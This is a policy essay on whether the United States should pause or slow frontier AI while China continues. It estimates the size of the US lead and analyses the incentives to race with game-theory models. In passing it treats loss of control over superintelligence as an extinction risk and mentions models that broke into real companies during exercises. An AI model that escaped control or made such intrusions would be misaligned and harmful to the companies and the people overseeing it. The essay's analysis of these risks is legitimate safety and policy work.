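The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law by October 2026, and MeriTalk reported that states were writing their own rules. Lieu had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down certain systems, but Congress had not passed it. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, told companies to go ahead and regulate themselves. Rendall and colleagues report that a cost-cutting drive in early 2025 targeted most federal employees working on AI for dismissal, including those working on safety. If American developers are more careful, it is mostly because the companies have chosen to be, and they could reverse that choice.

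A pause would change the competition between AI developers, which affects how careful they are. Anthropic says companies take fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. Chinese companies that had pulled well ahead of a paused American industry would feel less pressure from abroad, though they would still compete with one another. Ding questions whether a large American lead would be safer, citing a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues. In one version of the model, extra competitors increase the danger when capabilities are low but reduce it when they are higher.

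Chinese developers are probably less careful than US developers at present, at least about misuse. Nobody knows how the two groups would compare at controlling a superintelligence, because no developer has shown that it could control one.

### What an American lead would have to achieve

Even if Chinese developers are less careful, leaving them to continue alone does not necessarily make extinction more likely. Without a pause, both countries might build superintelligence, and humanity would face both risks. Suppose an American project carries a 10 percent chance of extinction and a Chinese project 20 percent. If both go ahead and the risks are independent, the total risk is 28 percent. If the United States pauses and China builds anyway, the total falls to 20 percent.

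This changes if a successful American project could stop the Chinese one or make it safe. Let s be the probability of that. The total risk without a pause is then

10% + 90% × (1 − s) × 20%,

which is less than 20 percent only if s is above about 0.44. If the Chinese project carried a 50 percent risk, continuing would be safer whenever s was above about 0.11. If Chinese developers were exactly as careful as American ones, continuing could never be the safer choice in this example.

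In the claim about survival, an American lead is therefore a means of making other countries' AI safer. To stop a Chinese project by force, the United States would need something close to a decisive strategic advantage. It could instead bargain with China or share better safety methods. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so Washington would have a similar reason to share a solution to alignment. It could also share a solution during a pause, though its researchers would have only existing models to study.

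### The case against racing on its own assumptions

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to superintelligence would be a disaster for the United States too, even on the assumptions that make losing the race look intolerable. They assume that superintelligence would let the first country to have it defeat any other, including a nuclear power, and that governments know this and put their own survival first.

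If the United States came close to building such a system, China and Russia would see a threat to their survival. They might strike American data centres and chip factories before it was ready, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited. In a war game about a race to transformative AI, the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

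Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this and find that each weakens the case for racing:

- Rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have no need to beat them.
- The United States might hide its project. But a project that size would need vast data centres, electricity and supplies, which rivals could observe.
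- Rivals might hold back because they expected to win. But then the race would be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

Spying creates a similar problem. The United States may not keep its lead if rivals can steal its research, but preventing the theft makes an attack more attractive to them.

If an AI system could defeat every foreign military, it could also defeat the American one, so losing control of it would be ruinous. The intelligence explosion needed for a lead that large would also make losing control more likely.

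Someone who expects AI to change the balance of power gradually can reject these assumptions, but then falling behind for a year or two is much less dangerous, and the case against a pause is no longer urgent. People who predict that the winner will take everything cannot reject them, and have to explain why the losers would not intervene before the race ends.

The critique does not show that a unilateral pause would be safe. If China continued alone, its project would threaten the United States in the same way that an American project threatens China. Washington could threaten or sabotage the Chinese project, as Beijing might do to an American one, but the risk of war would remain. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should prefer mutual restraint.

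### Three risks of racing and the best replies

Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of a race into war, loss of control and defeat for the United States. If China is not yet racing, American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

War could come even if superintelligence never gave anyone a decisive advantage. Governments can count missiles but have no reliable way to measure a rival's AI, so each side might expect to win. One side might enter a crisis unaware that hackers had already breached its systems. A country falling behind might let AI make nuclear launch decisions to save time. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power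 over work that looks harmless. This is a fair reply to the prediction of a first strike, though it would be weaker once an intelligence explosion was plainly under way.

A race would also make loss of control more likely by taking time and money from safety research and by encouraging secrecy. The least cautious developer might then decide the outcome for everyone. But this also supports the case against a unilateral pause, because if the least cautious developer is Chinese, American restraint will not stop it.

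Aschenbrenner had a better answer to the danger of losing control. In a 2024 essay quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The United States could build a lead, give up part of it to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment, and use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime. On this view, the United States should slow down later, when models are more dangerous and researchers can learn more from studying them.

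Anthropic thinks safety talks with China would go best if the United States had a large advantage. Bessent said during the Beijing summit in May 2026 that the American lead was why China wanted to discuss guardrails, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The talks took place while the United States was ahead, but China's own fear of the technology could explain its interest just as well. Ding warns that tighter chip controls would make cooperation harder, especially if governments later wanted to use the chips to check compliance with an agreement.

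Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work. It assumes that China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead, and that the United States could then make China accept its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unbearable losses. It also assumes an American government would want to spend its lead on safety. So far the Trump administration has shown little interest in that, and Guthrie and Lieu both rejected slowing down while the United States was still ahead. The plan gives the United States a good reason not to fall behind before the dangerous moment arrives, but then requires it to slow down and let China come closer.

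## How large the US lead is and how much slowing it would pay for

Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan is for the government to use the American lead as time for safety work, so it works only if the lead is large enough. Estimates from 2026 range from about three months to almost a year, largely because they measure different things.

### Measurements of the lead

One of the smallest figures for the lead comes from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models. As HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains, Raschka scores models on one fixed version of a benchmark index. He takes the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and finds when a closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer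 Fable 5.2 had 368 points.

This figure depends on when it is measured. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and it will grow daily until someone releases a better open model. Raschka also compares open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but there are American ones too, such as Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind when it came out.

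The gap looks wider in cybersecurity, which matters more to military planners than most benchmarks do. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open model tested was GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (also called Z.ai). In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On general capability, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four.

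All these figures show how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. For a pause, the time China would need to match today's best American models matters more. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was four to five months behind by the first measure. But scaling01 also estimated that Moonshot and Zhipu would each need almost nine months to match Claude Mythos Preview, counting from its announcement in April, with a plausible range of roughly 6.6 to 12.5 months.

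The forward estimate may have been too long. By early November Moonshot had matched Fable 5.1, a later Anthropic model, on Raschka's index. But indexes cover different skills. Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in coding but still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model in advanced mathematics. A reasonable working figure for the overall lead is six months, give or take a few.

### Unreleased models and computing power

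These comparisons mostly use publicly available models, so they miss any lead that American companies have in unreleased ones. Anthropic gave its staff access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up in July partly because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger models.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Based on the public models alone, one can still argue that the pace hardly changed apart from a jump at Mythos, but that is much harder to argue when the internal models are included.

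Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the true US lead is larger than it looks only if American companies hold theirs back for longer. They probably do, since scaling01 thinks more thorough American safety testing could by itself account for about a month of the difference.

Computing power gives some idea of what each country could build next. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had capacity equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes the method. Researchers counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred how much electricity the site could use. They then used Huawei's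 sales to estimate which chips were inside.

China has enough electricity but not enough good chips. Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese site using Huawei chips would do about 40 percent as much computing as an American site with the same power supply. Nationally, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

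Each further step in capability requires several times more computing, so a 16-fold advantage in computing does not make models 16 times better. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such an advantage in training should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The institute puts the actual lead at about six and a half months and attributes the difference to distillation.

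### How Chinese companies stay close

To distil a model, a developer sends it huge numbers of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's answers. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, points out that protecting the weights does not prevent this, because the developer needs only the responses. The American company's computers generate the training data, which frees scarce Chinese chips for other uses. Once one Chinese company has distilled an American model, others can distil from that company's model.

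Theft of the weights would immediately erase the lead on the stolen model. Keeping a model internal protects it from ordinary distillation but not from theft, so holding models back preserves the lead only if security is good.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls the whole advantage of following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. It includes using methods that American companies have already shown to work, buying the same training exercises more cheaply, and reading researchers' blog posts. Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Even so, Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers of knowledge are large enough to close the gap with the frontier companies.

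Chinese developers also depend on foreign chips. Remote access to data centres abroad provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to an Institute for Progress estimate in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. By early December 2026 the US Commerce Department had made remote access much harder, Nvidia had begun tracking the location of its chips, and American AI companies had cracked down on distillation. Tencent's president admitted that the company would train its models more slowly. Smaller companies such as Moonshot and Zhipu have fewer stockpiled chips and no other business to fund them.

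By a rough calculation, ending distillation and removing 45 percent of China's computing power could together produce a US lead of around 16 months, within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic has said tighter controls could secure. Ending distillation would add about six and a half months. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling adds a little over three. Removing 45 percent of China's computing power would raise the ratio from 16 to about 29, which adds just under three months. Enforcement would never be perfect, however, and the gain might be temporary. The bank UBS forecasts that domestic chipmakers could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025, according to Hindustan Times.

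### How long a lead would last

Suppose the United States is L months ahead, measured in months of progress at its normal speed. Call that speed 1. If the United States slows to speed u and China moves at speed v, China catches up after

L ÷ (v − u) months.

If the United States stops completely and China continues at its current pace, a six-month US lead lasts six months. If the United States instead slows to half of China's pace, it stays ahead for 12 months. China never catches up if it moves no faster than the United States.

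It also matters how much the slowdown delays more dangerous AI. If the United States progresses at a fraction u of its original pace, it falls behind its original schedule by (1 − u) months for every month until China catches up.

| US speed (u) | Chinese speed (v) | Months until China catches up | Months of delay by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 12 | 12 |
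| 0.5 | 0.75 | 24 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Never | Grows by half a month each month |

If China moves at the normal American speed, a six-month lead allows the United States six months of delay before China catches up. Slowing gently makes the lead last longer but doesn't increase the total delay, which can exceed six months only if China is slower too. In that case, slowing down allows more delay than a full pause. If China moves at three-quarters of the normal American speed, a US pause allows eight months of delay before China catches up, while moving at half speed allows 12.

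Estimates of v, China's speed of progress relative to that of the United States, conflict. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a calculation by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, that the length of tasks models can complete doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those doubling times represent the two countries' speeds, v is about 1.4, so a six-month lead would last only about four months in a full pause, and China would eventually catch up even if the United States never slowed. On Epoch AI's capability index, scaling01 found Moonshot improving at 13.8 points a year and Zhipu at 16.2, compared with 18.1 for Anthropic even without Mythos Preview, which puts v at about 0.8 to 0.9.

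The formula also assumes constant speeds, which would not hold in an intelligence explosion.

### Whether an American pause would slow China

Greg Casar, who wants a pause on the most advanced systems, argues that it would slow China too. "Chinese models currently get trained on American models," he said in September, according to MeriTalk. If he is right, opponents of a pause are wrong to assume that China would continue at full speed.

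The Institute for Progress's figures offer some support. ChinaTalk likewise estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. If China needed 13 months to make the remaining six and a half months of progress, it would be moving at half speed, as in the third row of the table.

But a pause would not end that help immediately. American companies would presumably keep selling access to their existing models, which would remain better than Chinese ones until China caught up. Chinese developers could keep copying them, so most of the slowdown might come only when they had nearly caught up and had little left to copy. Casar's argument therefore better supports the claim that China would not get far ahead of a paused United States than the claim that China would take much longer to catch up.

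Delaying releases could have a more immediate effect. In ChinaTalk's example, following the United States is worth six months of progress to China. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months' worth of fresh models to learn from, and the real gap might not shrink. The American companies would continue to improve their models in private, so this isn't pacing. ChinaTalk expects that limiting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would shorten the lead but probably not eliminate it.

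Nobody has measured the dependence directly. The Institute for Progress compared China's progress with what its computing power should have allowed, but talented researchers or better methods might explain part of the difference. In *America First*, mtslive proposes measuring what share of each foreign model's capability comes from public American models, and admits that the case for American action alone is speculative until someone does. On current evidence, Casar is probably right that a pause would slow China, but it is optimistic to assume that China would slow to half speed.

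### Amodei's plan

In February 2025 Dario Amodei described a plan much like Aschenbrenner's. He suggested in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* that if American companies were two years ahead, they could spend six months of that lead on safety and still be ahead. By September 2026 he no longer wanted to wait for a two-year lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not specify a rate, but he hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

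The second essay, published on 30 November, gives figures for the delays. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and will wait longer if that work is unfinished. The company has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. It now bars any new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the wait.

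Amodei compares this waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to build and is built with help from the previous one. A 60-day wait would stretch the cycle to eight months and a 90-day wait to nine, slowing progress to 75 or 67 percent of its former speed. The real slowdown would be smaller, since researchers could keep using older models. But if AI shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would stretch it to three or four months, so the rule would slow an intelligence explosion much more than ordinary progress.

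On China, Amodei wants to restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models better against theft, and stop unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. The second essay backs three bills on chip controls. In the calculation, the waiting period lowers u and the controls lower v. If the controls slow China at least as much as the waiting period slows the United States, the lead will not shrink. Even if the controls achieved nothing, a six-month lead would last two years with the United States at 75 percent speed.

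Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says this seems to be an argument against American companies stopping alone, which leaves it unclear whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause by everyone. Amodei also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer do so safely. thezvi finds no explanation of how Anthropic would know when it had reached that point.

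### Whether anyone would spend the lead

A government that values its lead highly may never be willing to give any of it up. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." The same reasoning would apply to a 12-month lead, especially if officials thought AI was about to become decisive.

No single company can use the national lead to slow down, either. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stops alone will lose its place to an American competitor before a Chinese one. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker notes. If Google or OpenAI is ahead while Anthropic waits, the United States loses little of its lead over China, but the delay also does little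 to slow frontier development. An effective slowdown would require a law or an agreement between the companies, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would face legal difficulties without government support.

Trying to enlarge the lead could also make China race harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after the first essay, the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Rendall and colleagues point out that scholars since Thucydides have seen shifts in power as a cause of war. Controls could also end China's dependence on American chips sooner. Washington allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, but Beijing has in effect blocked imports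 to encourage companies to use domestic chips.

These objections are stronger against building a two-year lead than against using the current lead to slow down. Enforcing existing rules on smuggling and distillation would be less provocative than trying to make Chinese progress impossible, though Chinese officials might not see much difference. The waiting period itself threatens no one, but if the United States made it conditional on ever tighter controls, China would have reason to see the whole package as an attempt to keep it behind.

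### What a year or two would buy

The present US lead is too short for Amodei's "extra year or two" if China continues at normal speed. A year's delay would use up 12 months of lead, and the United States has perhaps six. If the United States moved at half speed, China would have to slow to 75 percent of its normal speed for the delay to reach 12 months before China caught up, and to about 63 percent for the delay to reach 24 months. The government could continue the slowdown after losing the lead, but Amodei wants to avoid that.

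Even six months would be useful for some tasks. Companies could secure their weights, give evaluators access, test monitoring systems and fix the mistakes that let models break into real companies during exercises. Better security would also protect the US lead, which would make up for some of the time spent. Amodei also wants more time for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

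Solving alignment for superintelligence is a much harder problem, and nobody knows whether it would take one year or thirty. AI could speed up safety research, as it has other research, but only if companies devoted enough staff and computing power to it. The same delay would improve safety much less if a company spent it preparing for a larger training run.

The delay could be worthwhile without solving the whole problem. Suppose that using up the entire lead made Chinese domination 5 percentage points more likely. Leaving aside other downsides, such as later medical advances, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points, using the k of 0.12 from the earlier long-run example. With the k of 0.34 that counts only people alive now, the threshold would be 1.7 points.

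## How the value placed on dominance changes the incentives to race

A US slowdown gains more time if China slows down too, and China's choice depends partly on what it expects the United States to do. Each government's choice also depends on how much it wants to be ahead and fears being behind. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when these motives lead to a race.

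### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the prisoner's dilemma to describe the thinking of people who want their country to win a race to AGI. In this game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both race than if they both hold back.

In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. The table shows one country's payoffs, using the numbers from each pair of authors. Higher numbers mean better outcomes, and the rival's payoffs follow the same pattern.

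| This country | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 10 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back if its rival holds back, and 2 by racing and 0 by holding back if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. In the trust dilemma, a country whose rival holds back gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing, so neither country wants to break a pause that the other is keeping. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, but so is mutual racing, because a country that expects its rival to race will race as well to get 1 instead of 0.

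Katzke and Futerman's payoff table has 10,10 and 2,0 in the top row and 0,2 and 1,1 in the bottom row. These pairs match their description only if the column player's payoff comes first. Game theorists normally put the row player's payoff first, but under that convention a country would do best to cooperate whatever its rival did.

Racing alone scores only 2 because Katzke and Futerman think it risks war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home. They conclude that cooperation is preferable and strategically sound. But, as in their case against racing, they assume that superintelligence would be decisive and that states want it for security, not to dominate others. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake might value racing alone at more than 10, and the game would then be a prisoner's dilemma even with the same dangers.

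Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also get a trust dilemma by changing three payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race would make several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive strategic advantage. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the dangers and bring other benefits. They conclude that racing is generally in no country's interest.

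The last change matters most because, without it, racing alone and mutual restraint would both be worth 3, and a country would have no reason to prefer either. Someone who accepts that a race is dangerous and its prize doubtful, but expects little from cooperation, could therefore still deny that the race is a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also decline to say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to. In their final payoffs, racing is worth 1 in that case and restraint 0, but they add that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which could make restraint the better choice.

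The sizes of the payoffs matter when a country is unsure what its rival will do, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider only the order of theirs. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a country does better on average by holding back if its rival is more than 11 percent likely to hold back too. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, that threshold is 33 percent. A country needs less trust in its rival when a race looks worse compared with mutual restraint.

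### How the weight on dominance decides the game

An invented example makes it possible to keep the danger fixed and change only the value of dominance. Let extinction be worth 0 and mutual restraint 1. Let D be the value of being the sole leader in AI, and S the value of living under a rival's domination. Suppose that one country racing alone creates a 10 percent risk of extinction and two racing countries create a 20 percent risk. If both race and humanity survives, a coin toss decides which of them leads. A country can then expect:

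- 0.9 × D if it races alone
- 0.9 × S if it holds back while its rival races
- 0.8 × (D + S) ÷ 2 if both race

| D | S | Racing or holding back, if the rival holds back | Racing or holding back, if the rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.08 or 1 | 0.68 or 0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.99 or 1 | 0.64 or 0.45 | Trust dilemma |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 or 1 | 0.80 or 0.81 | Restraint always pays |

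A government that values sole leadership 20 percent more than mutual restraint will break a pause even if it is sure its rival is complying. If it values leadership only 10 percent more, it will keep the pause as long as it trusts its rival to do the same, so verification can solve a trust dilemma. If it also thinks that being dominated by its rival would be only slightly worse than mutual restraint, it will hold back even when its rival races, because the added risk from joining the race would outweigh the benefit.

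With these risks, a country is tempted to break a pause when D is above about 1.11. Fear of being left behind is enough to make it join a race when S is below 0.8 × D.

S is 1 minus k, where k is the badness of domination compared with extinction. In the earlier example, which counted only people alive now, k was 0.34, so S is 0.66. With D at 1.1, that produces a trust dilemma. The long-run k of 0.12 makes S 0.88, exactly the point where a country stops wanting to join a race. But these figures hold only if a rival's lead always results in domination. If it did so only one time in four, S would be above 0.9 for either k, and restraint would always be the better choice.

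One government with a strong desire for dominance is enough to start a race. Suppose S is 0.5 for both countries, but D is 1.2 for the United States and 1.1 for China. The United States races whatever China does. China would have preferred mutual restraint, but it now races too, because racing gives it 0.64 instead of 0.45. Both end up with less than the 1 they would have had under mutual restraint. American officials watching China race might conclude that it had wanted dominance all along, even though it raced only because it feared American dominance.

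D includes more than dominance. For instance, a country might value leading in AI because it would get new medicines sooner. If those benefits spread abroad, they would raise S as well as D, so a country would have more reason to break a pause but less reason to fear falling behind.

The incentive to break a pause also depends on the risk of extinction. If a country racing alone created only a 1 percent risk, any D above about 1.01 would tempt it to break the pause. At 30 percent, D would have to be above about 1.43. Two governments that want dominance equally can therefore have different incentives because they disagree about the risk.

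### How enmity reduces safety

If a race does start, the value of winning also affects how many precautions the competitors take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

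When μ is high, capability matters more than risk-taking. When μ is 1, a team can make up the largest possible gap in capability by abandoning all precautions.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's victory. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity plays much the same role as k. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

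In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose that there are n teams with the same safety level s, and one of them lowers its level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains ε × s × e ÷ μ. But it already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and that victory is now more dangerous, which costs it ε ÷ n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

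s = μ ÷ (e × n).

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With two teams and μ at 1, that chance is 50 percent when enmity is 1, 33 percent when enmity is 0.75, and zero when enmity is 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

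| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. More information about capability increases the risk compared with complete ignorance, because a team that knows it is weak will take risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut precautions. This counts against countries being more open about their progress, but Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

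Adding teams usually increases the danger. Ding cited the exception, which occurs when teams know only their own capability and when skill matters much more than risk-taking. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this version, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

When every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, which is how much each side minds losing, up to a maximum of 100 percent. A lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 20 percent when enmity is 1 and 40 percent when enmity is 0.5. This is a problem for plans to build an American lead and then use it for safety, because if the campaign to build the lead convinces both countries that losing would be intolerable, each month of lead will produce less caution.

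Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Their model doesn't allow a pause, however, because one team always builds the AI. They also assume that full precautions eliminate the risk of disaster, which no developer can promise for superintelligence.

### RAND's test for a prisoner's dilemma

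*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a formula for when a race becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, the United States and China each choose to develop AGI at a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first country to develop it receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x (less than 0.5) of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

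Against a rival at the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

If the loss is greater than the gain, the game is a trust dilemma, though Abraham and colleagues use the broader term "coordination game".

Suppose that x is 0.2, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 40. Accelerating alone brings an expected gain of 18, which exceeds the 12 that a country loses by accelerating, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loser got 70 instead, perhaps because the winner shared the benefits of AGI, the gain would fall to 9 and mutual restraint would become stable. The incentive to race depends on the gap between winning and losing, so a government can reduce it by making its own victory less threatening to the other side.

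The danger in this model is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country gains nothing by holding back once its rival has accelerated. In the invented example, a second racing country doubled the risk, so restraint could be the better choice even against a racing rival. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if two racers created more danger than one.

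They also consider a version in which the countries choose again each round until one of them develops AGI. Each could promise to keep the baseline pace as long as the other does, and to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, this threat can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that mutual restraint brings better returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration. The threat is much weaker if AGI may be only a round or two away, because a country that cheats might win before the punishment has any effect. On this account, a mutual pause would be easier to sustain if it began well before AGI was near.

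A later model from the same institute gives less reason to expect that repeated rounds alone will produce restraint. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that the United States and China sabotage each other in a single round, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only once Root lets the risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation build up over time.

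### When one country is ahead

The United States and China are not evenly matched, although most of these models assume they are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one country start with an advantage. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. In the model, a country values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − W, and losing control at −C. W is larger when the countries are more hostile or when winning quickly brings military power. A country that races develops AI faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control.

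Compared with winning, a country is worse off by W if a rival wins safely and by 1 + C if control is lost. The ratio W/(1 + C) is a version of k, and Roussel and colleagues' formulas give simple thresholds for it. Suppose the countries are level and the outcome of the race is fairly predictable. If k is above about 0.39, the only stable result is a race. If it is between 0.10 and 0.39, the countries face a trust dilemma. Below 0.10, each pauses whatever the other does. With twice as much uncertainty about the technology, the thresholds rise to 0.57 and 0.32, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins.

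A lead makes the leading country more willing to pause and the follower less willing. Suppose that the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, and that k is 0.3. The leader pauses even if its rival races, because it would still win about 62 percent of the time and would avoid the risk of losing control of its own system. The follower races, because this raises its chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent. It would join the pause only if its k were below about 0.22.

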